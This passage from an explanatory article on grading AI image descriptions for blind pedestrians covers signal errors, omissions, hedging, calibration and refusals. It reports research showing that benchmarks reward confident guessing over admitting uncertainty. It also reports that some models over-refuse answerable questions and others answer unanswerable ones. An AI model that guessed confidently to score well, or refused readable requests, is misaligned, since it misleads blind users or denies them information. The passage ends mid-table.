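where *w* is the weight of a hazard and *x* is 1 if the answer to its main question is "yes" and −1/8 if it is "no". A score up to 0.15 means "safe", and a score of 0.7 or more means "high risk". Each stretch of street gets the score of its most dangerous image, so that safe images can't dilute a dangerous one.

Dilution still happens within an image, however. If a construction zone blocks the pavement and the other seven answers are "no", the score is (1 − 4.4/8) / 5.4 = 0.08, which the map would show as safe. The crossing with the scooter, with "yes" for the crossing and the obstacle and "no" for everything else, scores 0.125 and is also "safe". The state of the signal makes no difference, because only the eight main questions count towards the score.

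Valls and Sanchez-Riera also measured how far each model's risk scores were from scores based on the human answers. InstructBLIP had the smallest average error, 0.12, although it missed two-thirds of the hazards. LLaVA and Qwen-VL both had 0.14. This measure counts a risk score that is too low the same as one that is too high, and a model can do better on it by giving scores that look cautious on average than by finding the hazards that could injure someone.

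*Walk Well* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WalkVLM, a model that gives short reminders to people with visual impairments as they walk, and a data set of 12,000 annotated video clips. Annotators gave each clip a danger level based on traffic flow and how smooth the surface was. But they rated traffic flow by the number of visible pedestrians, so a road with one fast car and no pedestrians could be rated less dangerous than a busy shopping street.

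A scene's danger level could help a grader estimate exposure, the chance that a hazard is present, but it doesn't measure how serious an error is. A wrong shop name may be harmless even in a dangerous scene, and a user who isn't told about a step in a quiet park can fall and break a wrist.

WalkVLM's six types of reminder are closer to a basis for grading errors:

- a stationary obstacle
- a junction or turn
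- the width of the path and whether the user can get through
- an approaching person or vehicle
- drifting away from the path
- a landmark, such as a road sign or traffic light

A grader would still have to split the last type, because misreading a traffic light is more likely to kill someone than misreading a street name.

### Critical omissions as images get worse

Cheng and Li introduced a measure aimed at the things a description leaves out. The Critical Omission Rate is the share of images in which the model fails to mention at least one safety-critical object that is present, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a traffic sign. For *N* images,

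$$\text{COR} = \frac{\text{images with at least one critical object unmentioned}}{N}$$

They compared it with a hallucination rate, the average share of mentioned objects that aren't in the scene. The images came from Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving photographs. The researchers darkened them, added motion blur or covered part of them with a rectangle, each at three levels of severity. The results for Qwen2-VL, the only one of the three models in the main comparison that writes text, were:

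| Image | Hallucination rate | Critical Omission Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12% | 72% |
| Severe low light | 15% | 70% |
| Severe motion blur | 17% | 86% |
| 8% covered | 8% | 74% |
| 15% covered | 7% | 84% |
| 25% covered | 9% | 78% |

Motion blur increased the rates of both hallucinations and omissions. Covering part of the image with a rectangle reduced hallucinations but increased omissions. A developer who looked only at hallucinations would conclude that the descriptions had improved.

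CLIP and SigLIP, which choose objects from a list instead of writing descriptions, were exceptions to this pattern. Their omission rates were lower when part of the image was covered, with CLIP's falling from 94% to between 80% and 84%. A model that can choose only a limited number of objects has to leave some out of a crowded scene, so its omission rate depends partly on that limit.

Small differences between the rows may also be due to chance. Every Critical Omission Rate in the study is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 images per condition. If so, the difference between 72% and 78% is three images.

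A single unmentioned traffic sign is enough for an image to count toward the 72% rate on clean images, so the rate doesn't show that 72% of the descriptions were dangerous. The rate also draws on the model's answers to yes/no questions, such as whether a pedestrian is visible. Cheng and Li found the objects in the descriptions by matching keywords, which can miss unusual wording. They compared each description with the original image, so omitting a pedestrian counted even when the rectangle hid that pedestrian. The model couldn't have seen the pedestrian, but it could have said that something was blocking the view, and the measure gives no credit for such a warning.

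At the crossing, the Critical Omission Rate detects the failure of description C, "A street with shops", which a hallucination count misses. But it doesn't detect the false "walk" in description A, because that description mentions the signal, and a signal reported in the wrong state doesn't count as omitted. An evaluation that used this measure would still need a separate rate for false "walk" reports.

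### The wrong side and the wrong distance

Someone walking with an app will hear "There is a crossing on your left" as an instruction to turn left, even though it only describes a place. If the crossing is actually on the right, turning left may take them into the road. That one wrong word makes the description dangerous, even though the model identified the crossing correctly.

Small errors in direction matter too. Navigation apps and researchers often give directions as positions on a clock face, where one hour is 30 degrees. Someone who crosses a 12-metre road one hour off course reaches the other side about 7 metres from where they meant to. They have probably left the marked crossing and may have walked into the middle of the junction.

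Like errors about signals, distance errors are more dangerous in one direction than the other. If a description puts the kerb ten steps away and it is only four, the user may walk into the road without expecting it. The opposite error makes them slow down early and lose a little time. At the far kerb, understating the distance is worse, because a user who believes they have reached the pavement may stop while still in the road. The grade therefore depends on what lies at the end of the distance and whether the description overstated or understated it, not only on the size of the error.

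The chair experiments by Li and colleagues show that a model can consistently favor one side. They asked models which of two chairs was closer to the camera, then mirrored some of the photographs. In one pair of mirror images, GPT-4V was correct 97% of the time when the left chair was closer, but 61% of the time when the right chair was. In a second pair, it was correct 81% of the time when the left chair was closer and 13% when the right chair was. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to favor the right chair, while GPT-4o was correct in at least 99% of runs on every photograph.

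The researchers could measure this because they repeated each of these questions 100 times. They report 3,400 queries in total, although they ran each navigation request only ten times. Repetition distinguishes inconsistent errors from consistent ones, which look the same in a single test. If a model's answers vary, a user who asks twice may notice. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted two chairs in all 100 answers about one scene that had three, so asking again about the same photograph would only have made a user more confident in the wrong answer.

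Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, made directions and distances separate criteria. They first asked eight blind and low-vision people to judge model-written guidance in two rounds of tests. Participants preferred concrete directions and distances to general warnings such as "watch out for cars". The researchers then had sighted annotators rate guidance for indoor and street scenes on seven criteria:

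| Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|
| Direction accuracy | 5 if every direction is right, 4 if one is wrong, down to 1 if none is right |
| Depth accuracy | the same scale, for distances in metres or steps |
| Hallucination | 1 if there is none, 0 if the answer invents or repeats things, or puts the steps in the wrong order |
| Safety | from 1 (no safe or workable actions) to 5 (entirely safe and workable) |
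| Sufficiency | from 1 to 5, for whether the user gets all the information they need |
| Conciseness | from 1 to 5 |
| Overall quality | from 1 ("not useful at all") to 5 ("very useful") |

The first two criteria improve on counting objects because they treat naming the wrong side as an error in its own right. But an answer loses one point for a wrong direction whether it sends the user towards a wall or into traffic. Kim and colleagues warn that a single spatial inaccuracy poses critical risks for blind users, yet an answer with such an error can still score 4 out of 5 for direction.

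The safety rating doesn't fully capture these errors. Annotators rated most answers as entirely safe, even though the models often got directions and distances wrong. "Turn right and walk five steps" is generally safe, but not if there is a road on the right, so the grader has to judge the action and the direction together.

An example in the paper shows how easily a reader can miss a left-right error. The request is to enter the first building on the left, which the answer correctly places at 11 o'clock. The first step then says "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction," but 10 o'clock is on the left. The researchers present this answer as a safer and more actionable version of an earlier one. A blind user might notice the contradiction but would have to guess which half of the sentence to follow.

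Users may also act on a wrong description long after they hear it. *SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2025) presents a prototype that describes street-level imagery so that blind people can study a route before they travel. The researchers judged 72% of its descriptions accurate. The errors were often plausible additions, misread text or spatial mix-ups, which blind users may not detect. If a description wrongly mentions an audible signal at a busy crossing, the error does no harm while the user is at home and has time to check it. But someone who chooses the route because of the signal may later find themselves at a crossing they can't judge safely.

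### What a cane, a guide dog or an audible signal changes

The same error can be trivial for one pedestrian and dangerous for another, depending on what other information they have about the street. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 108 studies of navigation aids, describes what traditional aids can detect. A white cane finds obstacles on the ground, changes in texture and drops such as kerbs, but misses low-hanging signs, barriers and other objects at head height. A guide dog steers around obstacles and stops at crossings, but neither aid lets the user read signs.

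An audible signal tells the pedestrian directly when the walk phase has begun. Applied to the errors in this section, these aids would make roughly the following differences:

| Error | White cane | Guide dog | Audible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "walk" | no help | stops at the kerb, but the user decides when to cross | contradicts the error |
| Scooter left out | usually finds it | usually steers around it | no help |
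| Low sign at head height left out | misses it | may steer around it | no help |
| Invented obstacle | finds nothing there | walks on | no help |
| Kerb closer than described | finds the drop | stops before the road | may reveal that the crossing is near |
| Crossing on the wrong side | no help until the kerb | may follow the user's wrong instruction | may reveal where the crossing is |

An audible signal helps only if it works and the user can hear it over the traffic. A tone from another crossing at the same junction could seem to confirm an AI description that wrongly reports a "walk" signal.

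Blind pedestrians listen to the traffic moving alongside them to judge when to cross, and a spoken description can weaken this check, which is one of their best. Zandi and colleagues report that a constant stream of spoken warnings can overload hearing and make navigation worse. If an app is still describing shopfronts when a car approaches, the user may not hear the car. A long description can therefore make a false report of a "walk" signal more dangerous, even if the rest of the description is accurate.

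A grader should record which aids the user has, but lower the grade only when an aid would almost certainly reveal the error in time. For a cane user, leaving out a scooter may be a minor error, but leaving out a sign at head height could still lead to a head injury. Wrongly reporting a "walk" signal keeps its grade for someone with a cane or a guide dog, because a cane can't detect the signal's state and a guide dog leaves the decision to cross to its owner. If the test doesn't say whether the crossing has an audible signal, the grader should assume it has none.

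## Scoring hedges, omissions and refusals against confident errors

A model that can't read a pedestrian signal through glare can still report "walk" as a fact, as description A of the crossing does. It can also hedge the report (D), decline to read the signal (E) or leave the signal out (C). To score these choices, a grader has to estimate how much each one could harm the user.

### How sure a system should be before it says "walk"

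The earlier threshold for "walk" compared it with reporting "stop". To compare it with declining to answer, let *p* again be the probability that the signal shows walk, *L* the expected loss when a user acts on a false "walk", and *c* the cost to the user of getting no answer. Assume for now that the user always does what the app says. Saying "walk" then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and declining costs *c*. Saying "walk" is the better choice only if

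$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

In the earlier worked example, stepping off the kerb on a false "walk" had an expected loss equal to 1,000 five-minute detours. Suppose declining to answer has a loss of one detour, because the user has to take another photograph or find someone to ask. Then *c* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, and the system should be more than 99.9% sure before it says "walk".

Saying "stop" whenever in doubt keeps the user from learning that the app can't see the signal. One false "stop" seems to do even less harm, since it adds only a 90-second wait, but the user then photographs the same glare at the next phase and hears "stop" again. If this does as much harm on average as two detours, the same formula gives a threshold of 50% for saying "stop".

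Engineers have used this reasoning since the 1950s. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading printed characters as a decision problem in which the designer assigns weights to the consequences in advance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives what engineers now call Chow's rule in modern notation. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, rejecting the case carries a penalty of *c*, and the system answers only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, the system must be more than 80% sure to answer. Dividing both penalties at the crossing by 1,000 turns the formula above into this rule.

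The rule only works if the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimates stop Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If a system assigns its "walk" reports a 99.95% probability of being right but they are right 97% of the time, they will pass the 99.9% threshold, and each will have an expected loss of 30 detours. To show with 95% confidence that the reports meet that threshold, a tester would need about 3,000 of them in a row without an error.

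Some developers won't want to set a penalty for declining to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative, in which the system answers as many cases as it can while keeping the error rate among its answers below a target. A developer could require that no more than one "walk" report in 1,000 is false. This rule is easy to explain to users, but it limits only the average error rate. With thousands of easy daytime readings, the system could meet the target even if a few night-time reports were little better than guesses.

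### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Suppose glare hides the signal in 100 photographs, and 40 of the signals show "walk". A model that always answers "walk" scores 40, and one that always answers "I don't know" scores 0. If users acted on every answer, the 60 false "walk" answers would do as much harm as 60,000 detours under the assumptions above, while the 100 abstentions would do as much harm as 100 detours.

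Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, however low the model's confidence in its answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading and gave abstentions no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that such scoring is one reason confident errors survive training.

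They propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*, and that graders should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where *p* is now the probability that the answer is right. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the model is more than |
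|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure |
| 1 | 50% sure |
| 3 | 75% sure |
| 9 | 90% sure |
| 100 | 99.0% sure |
| 999 | 99.9% sure |

The paper lists a deduction of 2 for a target of 75%, but by its own formula, a deduction of 2 makes answering worthwhile from 67% confidence. The crossing needs a deduction of 999.

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) had already applied the same idea to questions about images in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, which introduced a score called effective reliability. An answer that is at least partly right gets its ordinary accuracy, a wrong one gets a fixed penalty, and an abstention gets zero. They tested four models with penalties of 1, 10 and 100. The most accurate, CLIP-ViL, answered 70% of questions correctly. At a penalty of 100, it scored −2,163 when it had to answer everything, where a perfect score would be 100. With an added component that selected which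 questions to answer, it answered only 11% of them and scored 8, slightly better than the 0 it would have scored by never answering. Those models are long out of date, but a current model that always answers would also score below zero at this penalty unless it was about 99% accurate.

Large penalties also magnify mistakes in the answer key, because one correct answer marked wrong cancels a hundred right ones. Whitehead and colleagues therefore checked the penalised answers by hand. Nearly all were wrong, and correcting the scores of the rest did not change the ranking of the models.

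Both schemes deduct the same amount whatever a question is about. Kalai and colleagues think that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This is a good reason for a general-purpose test to use arbitrary thresholds, but the designers of a test of street descriptions know how the descriptions will be used, so they can set one threshold for the signal and another for the awning. In the worked example, acting on a wrong awning colour loses the user half a detour on average. If getting no answer loses the user about as much, the threshold is zero and the model may as well guess.

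### What a hedge is worth

In practice people don't act on everything they hear. Let *r* be the chance that the user acts on a statement. The expected loss from a hedged "walk" that turns out to be false is then (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L*, so a hedge prevents injuries only to the extent that it lowers *r*. Users who don't act have to wait or check, which costs them *c*. The total is

$$r\,(1-p)\,L + (1-r)\,c$$

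If a hedge only makes users less likely to act on a guess, its expected harm is a weighted average of the harm from acting on the guess and the harm from not acting, so it can't beat the better of a plain statement and a plain refusal. To improve on both, the hedge has to make users act more often when the guess is right than when it is wrong. For example, a description that guesses a crossing signal shows "walk" could also tell users what to listen for.

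Suppose the model is 90% sure that the signal shows walk. Acting on the report has an expected loss of 100 detours, and declining to give one has a loss of 1. If users act on one in ten hedged "walk" reports whatever the signal shows, the hedge has an expected loss of 10.9. Suppose instead that the hedge tells them to listen for the audible signal, and they go ahead on 80% of the correct "walk" reports. The hedge then has a lower expected loss than declining only if they act on fewer than about 7 in 1,000 of the incorrect ones. "I can't read the signal" will therefore usually be a better answer than "it may be showing walk". A hedged guess is more useful for a bus number, since the user can ask the driver and loses little if the guess is wrong.

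The same penalties can apply to the crossing scene, where *p* is 0 because the signal shows stop. All the numbers below are assumptions, measured in detours.

| Description | Chance that the user steps off | Loss from stepping off | Cost of waiting or checking | Loss from the unmentioned scooter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The pedestrian signal shows walk" | 0.4 | 400 | 0.6 | 0 | 400.6 |
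| C: "A street with shops" | 0.2 | 200 | 0.8 | 3 | 203.8 |
| D: "may be showing walk, but glare makes it hard to read" | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 100.9 |
| E: "I cannot read the signal" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The 0.4 comes from the earlier example. The 0.2 is based on the assumption that some users will think a crossing has no signals if the description mentions none, and will cross when the traffic sounds quiet. The scooter figure is based on a 30% chance of walking into the scooter and a loss equal to 10 detours.

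E ranks best by a wide margin, and moderate changes to the numbers won't alter that. The order of C and D is much less certain. It reverses if people act more often when told the signal "may be showing walk" than when told nothing about it. That depends on how strongly hedges affect behaviour, which the next section covers.

A rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same order for the descriptions it can place. It grades honesty from 1 to 5, with 1 for answers that are confident and entirely wrong, 2 for answers that are unconfident and entirely wrong, and 3 for "I don't know". A, D and E would get 1, 2 and 3. These steps are equal, but in the table, moving from A to D saves about 300 detours and moving from D to E saves 97. The rubric also treats the absence of hedging as confidence, so C, "A street with shops", could pass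 as a confident, correct answer because it is true and contains no hedge.

### Stated gaps, silent gaps and vague answers

| Kind of incompleteness | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stated gap | "I cannot see the signal." | They still need to find out what the signal shows. |
| Silent gap | "A street with shops." | Nothing about the signal, or about its absence from the description. |
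| Vague answer | "The crossing has a working pedestrian signal." | There is a signal, but they don't learn whether to cross. |

A vague answer can mislead more than an omission because it sounds complete. A pedestrian told that the signal is working may assume the model looked at it and would have mentioned a stop signal.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) offers a way to score vagueness in answers about dates and places. A correct answer scores higher the more it narrows down the possibilities, so the right month scores higher than the right decade. A wrong answer scores −1 however vague it is, and giving no answer scores 0. A model can therefore give a broader answer when it is unsure, but it scores lower if it does so needlessly.

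Graders can judge a vague description better by whether all the possibilities it leaves open call for the same action than by how few it leaves open. If they do, the description is complete enough. For example, "The kerb is four to ten steps ahead" leaves a wide range, but a blind pedestrian still knows to slow down now. If the possibilities call for different actions, the description should count as a silent gap unless it also says what is missing. "The tablet is either 100 mg or 200 mg" leaves only two possibilities, but nobody can safely choose a dose from it.

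Graders have to apply this to each relevant fact separately. Description E says it is missing information about the signal but doesn't mention the scooter, and admitting one gap doesn't excuse the other. If E also mentioned the scooter, its score in the table would fall from 4 to 1.

Some gaps are avoidable. Somil and colleagues found that all four models in their prescription test left more fields blank when the handwriting was difficult but recoverable than when it was clear. They count these blanks as missed content rather than caution. The patient does lose that content, but a model that would probably misread a medicine's name is right to leave it out, even if a pharmacist could read it. The model's fault is poor reading, and a grader who penalises the blank as heavily as a wrong name would push the model towards guessing. The model should still say which line it couldn't read.

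### When an omission is worse than an invention

Jayaraman built his prescription reader to "fail toward omission" because he considers inventing a medicine worse than leaving one out. Cheng and Li, who study driving, say that failing to recognise a pedestrian can be more severe than hallucinating an irrelevant object, so they measure critical omissions.

Cheng and Li compare a critical omission with an irrelevant invention, while Jayaraman compares missing and invented medicines, both of which matter. The two rankings would probably still differ if both compared equally important facts, because a driver who gets no warning keeps driving, while a sighted patient who gets no suggestion still has the paper prescription.

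A silent omission leaves people doing what they would have done without the information, while an invented detail prompts them to do something else. In both cases, the potential harm is the risk of what they do.

| Situation | What the person does if told nothing | Silent omission | Invention | Usually worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver approaching a pedestrian | drives on | hits the pedestrian | brakes for nobody | omission |
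| Sighted patient with a paper prescription | reads the paper | loses a little time | may take the wrong medicine | invention |
| Blind patient alone with the same prescription | takes the medicines the app named | misses a medicine | may take the wrong medicine | depends on the medicines |
| Person with a nut allergy checking a snack | eats it | has an allergic reaction | goes without the snack | omission |
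| Blind pedestrian waiting for "walk" | keeps waiting | waits longer | steps into traffic | invention |

Stating a gap is usually safer than leaving it silent because people then know to check another source. A blind patient who hears "there is a third medicine, but I can't read its name" knows to phone the pharmacy. The same reasoning explains why Jayaraman ranks a program that suggests nothing, without explanation, as less harmful than one that leaves out a single medicine. A sighted user who sees an empty screen will go back to the paper document, but may mistake a partial list for a full one.

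### Hedging everything

If graders penalize hedged errors less, a model can add "may" to every sentence to avoid the full penalty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) face this objection in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* because they want researchers to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They concede that uniform hedging "provides no signal". A model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

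Proper scoring rules, described in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), penalise a model for stating the same confidence in every reading when its accuracy varies. Under these rules, a model gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence. The best-known example is log-loss. If the stated confidence is *q*, the loss is −ln *q* when the statement is true and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is false. Suppose half of a model's signal readings come from clear photographs, where it is right 99% of the time, and half from photographs with glare, where it is right 50% of the time. If it states 74.5% every time, it is calibrated, but the user can't tell which readings to doubt, and its average loss is 0.57. If it states 99% for the clear photographs and 50% for the others, it is still calibrated, the user can tell which readings to doubt, and the average loss falls to 0.37.

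Evaluators can multiply the log-loss by a severity weight to penalize misplaced confidence about the signal more than misplaced confidence about the awning. But within this score they shouldn't give a false "walk" a larger multiplier than a false "stop", because a model would then score better by understating its confidence in "walk". They should instead account for the difference between the two errors when setting the threshold for saying "walk".

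Descriptions rarely contain percentages, so someone has to judge how certain the wording sounds. *MetaFaith* (2025) compares the decisiveness of each statement with the model's internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages over *N* statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\right|$$

A model might be 60% confident that the signal shows "walk" and 95% confident about the scooter. If it states both flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, it scores 0.78. If it hedges both, with a decisiveness of 0.6, it scores 0.83, and if it hedges only the signal, it scores 0.98. The measure thus favours hedging the statement the model doubts. But it doesn't compare the statements with the photograph. A model that is completely sure of a false "walk" and states it flatly gets a perfect score on that statement, so this measure can only supplement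 a penalty for harm.

### Refusing too much

A refusal denies blind people information that sighted people get by looking. Abstaining to avoid errors can also withhold many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model got 25% of its answers wrong, and its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as models' confidence does in published tests. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the least certain answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. The simulation represents factual questions in text, and a model's confidence may be more or less reliable when it reads a signal from a photograph.

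Current vision-language models usually answer questions even when the image doesn't contain the answer. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) asked models questions about ordinary photographs, some answerable from the image and some not. When not prompted to abstain, three closed models declined only 16.3% of the unanswerable questions, and eight open models declined 11.4%. When asked directly whether each question was answerable, the closed models identified 94.9% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected 31.6% of the answerable ones.

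Whether an app should run such a check before answering depends on how harmful a wrong answer could be and how often users ask unanswerable questions. If half of all questions were unanswerable, and the models' answers to the rest were correct, the check would prevent 79 invented answers for every 30 correct ones it blocked. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, it would block more than three correct answers for each invented one it prevented. Losing that many correct answers is justified for questions about pedestrian signals but not for questions about awnings, so an app could reserve the check for questions where a mistake could injure someone.

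Telling models to say when they lack information has mixed results. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on questions about videos that blind people had filmed. On questions the video couldn't answer, the models scored between 7.7% and 17.7%. One replied "Amazon" when asked what a parcel said, although the video didn't show enough to tell. An instruction to reply "Not enough information" where appropriate helped every model, but most remained at or below 50%, and the two that improved most also began giving this reply to answerable questions. The answer key may account for some of the low scores, because it required "not enough information" even for questions such as whether a certain object was in the image, where a plain "no" could be correct.

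Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, accounts for unnecessary refusals by limiting how many correct answers a model may lose when it learns to abstain. In a multiple-choice test, a small classifier decided when an existing model should choose "none of the above" instead of its own answer. At its default threshold, the classifier made the model abstain correctly on 92% of the unanswerable questions, but it also replaced 298 correct answers with abstentions. With a threshold chosen so that the model lost correct answers on at most 0.5% of the calibration questions, only 8 correct answers were replaced, and the model abstained correctly on 74% of the unanswerable questions.

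The limit protects access, but it treats every lost answer as equally valuable and ignores the harm from the errors that remain. The default threshold caught about 915 more unanswerable questions but lost 290 more correct answers. If those questions had been about pedestrian signals, the default would have been a much better setting.

Paired questions catch both unnecessary refusals and confident errors. *Dr. No* (2026) reports dual accuracy, which gives credit only if a model answers a solvable question correctly and abstains on an unsolvable version of it. Testers could photograph the same pedestrian signal with and without glare. A model that always declined would get no credit for the pair, and neither would one that always guessed. But a false "walk" on the glare photograph would lower the score no more than an unnecessary refusal on the clear one.

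### Charging for needless warnings

Hedging every sentence can make the important hedge less effective. Suppose a model says that there may be a scooter, the shop may have a blue awning and the signal may be showing walk. The user can't check everything and may learn to ignore the word "may". If that made the user more likely to act on the hedged "walk" in description D, raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.3, the description's expected loss would rise from 100 detours to 300, even though its wording about the signal hadn't changed.

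The formula already implies a penalty for a needless hedge, because when the statement is true, every user who stops to check incurs *c* without any benefit. The following rules extend this to the other cases.

| What the description does | Charge |
|---|---|
| States a falsehood with no sign of doubt | *L* × the chance that the user acts on it |
| Hedges a falsehood, names the doubtful detail and gives a usable way to check it | *L* × the lower chance that the user acts on it, plus the cost of checking |
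| Adds only a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes" | the same as with no hedge |
| Leaves out a relevant fact without saying so | the expected loss from what the user does without it |
| Declines to report something the photograph shows clearly | *c* |
| Declines, with a reason, when nobody could read the photograph | 0 |
| Hedges something true and clearly visible | *c* × the chance that the user stops to check |

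The user also loses time when the photograph is unreadable, but every model gets the same photograph, so deducting points for that lost time wouldn't help compare them. A check is "usable" only if the person can carry it out. "Look for the green figure" is useless to someone who can't see the signal, while "wait for the audible signal, if there is one" may help.

Under these rules, a model that hedges or refuses everything receives a small penalty for each fact it could have reported plainly. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, refusing to read 1,000 clear signals incurs the same total penalty as one false "walk" that a user acts on. This is too lenient towards refusals for some users. A pedestrian on a busy street can ask a passer-by, but someone alone at night may have to abandon the journey. If a refusal is as bad for that person as 20 detours, the threshold for saying "walk" falls from 99.9%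 to 98%. Evaluators therefore need to ask blind users how much a refusal harms them before setting *c*.

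## How people act on hedged and confident descriptions

The scores for hedged statements depend on how likely the user is to act on them, and so far that likelihood has been assumed. In the crossing example, the hedge in description D cut the assumed chance of stepping off the kerb from 0.4 to 0.1. Experiments with captions, text answers and a puzzle game give very different estimates of how much a hedge changes what people do, and none involved physical danger.

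### Captions that admitted doubt

Automatic captions contained hedges long before vision-language models became common. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but incomplete, and four were completely wrong. The captions included phrases expressing the software's confidence, such as "I'm not really sure but I think" or "I'm 98% sure". The researchers explained these phrases to the participants and warned them that some captions would be wrong.

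Participants mostly believed the captions anyway. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged her followers to prove wrong those who say "our best days are behind us". The picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but its low-confidence caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said she only half trusted captions and asked her daughter to check pictures before she shared them, yet she would probably have retweeted this one as a photo of a skateboarder. Another tweet linked to an article about gay people in Italy, and its hedged caption described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant supposed the tennis player might be gay.

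The participants noticed the hedges. One laughed at "I think it's a tree but I'm not sure", and another said the confidence statements were the least useful part because everyone knows the captions come from an algorithm. But when a caption didn't fit the tweet, they looked for an explanation that would connect the two instead of concluding that the caption was wrong.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people to test whether different wording would help. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives examples of the doubt expressed in words ("there's a small chance I could be wrong") and in numbers ("there's a 20% chance I could be wrong"). Participants were more likely to blame a mismatch on the caption when it emphasised the chance of error instead of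 the chance of being right. On this evidence, "there's a 20% chance I could be wrong" is a better hedge than "I'm 80% sure", although both give the same probability.

The experiment measured how people explain a mismatch, so its results apply only when people notice one. A pedestrian who hears a false "walk" may not notice the error. The stakes in the experiment were also social. The participant who would have shared the Clinton photo expected her friends to complain about it, which is much less serious than an injury.

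### The wording of the hedge

Research on text assistants provides more detailed evidence on wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
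| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Small changes in wording greatly affected how often people relied on a description. For example, they relied on "quite sure" far more often than on "pretty sure", though many speakers would use the two interchangeably. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The exact order of similar phrases could therefore easily change in a larger sample, but the gap between "maybe" and "certain" is too wide to be due to chance.

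A grader who only records whether a statement contains a hedge would therefore lose much information. "I'm fairly sure the signal shows walk" admits some doubt, but people relied on "I'm fairly sure" as often as on the neutral "I would answer it's". The hedge should therefore not reduce the penalty if the signal shows stop.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers with answers that began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure". Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) report in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that the hedges lowered people's confidence in the answers and how often they accepted them. But a study has to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately to show whether a hedge reduces harm.

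### A puzzle with a hidden board

Poelitz and colleagues used a puzzle game to study this. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI system, the Worker, which piece to place where. The Worker can't see the target, but sees 24 pieces, many of them alike. The Helper can't see the Worker's board and has to judge from its message whether it chose the right piece. A blind person listening to an AI description also has to judge it without seeing what it describes, though a mistake in the game could at worst lead to a misplaced puzzle piece.

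The researchers showed recorded turns from this game to 210 adults in the United Kingdom, none of whom reported a visual impairment. For each turn, participants estimated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the Worker to explain or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions:

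- *Generic:* the Worker's original message, which was often vague
- *Described:* the same message with a precise description of the piece it had placed
- *Hedged:* the described message, with an expression of doubt added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones
- *Self-hedged:* the described message with the same expression of doubt, added when the model's own stated beliefs about the right piece were widely spread
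- *Visible board:* the original message, with the board in view

The Worker, GPT-4.1, chose the right piece in only 36% of these turns. The last column below gives the number of wrong moves participants would accept in 100 turns, calculated from that figure and the acceptance rates.

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted per 100 turns |
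|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 | 50 |
| Described | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 | 36 |
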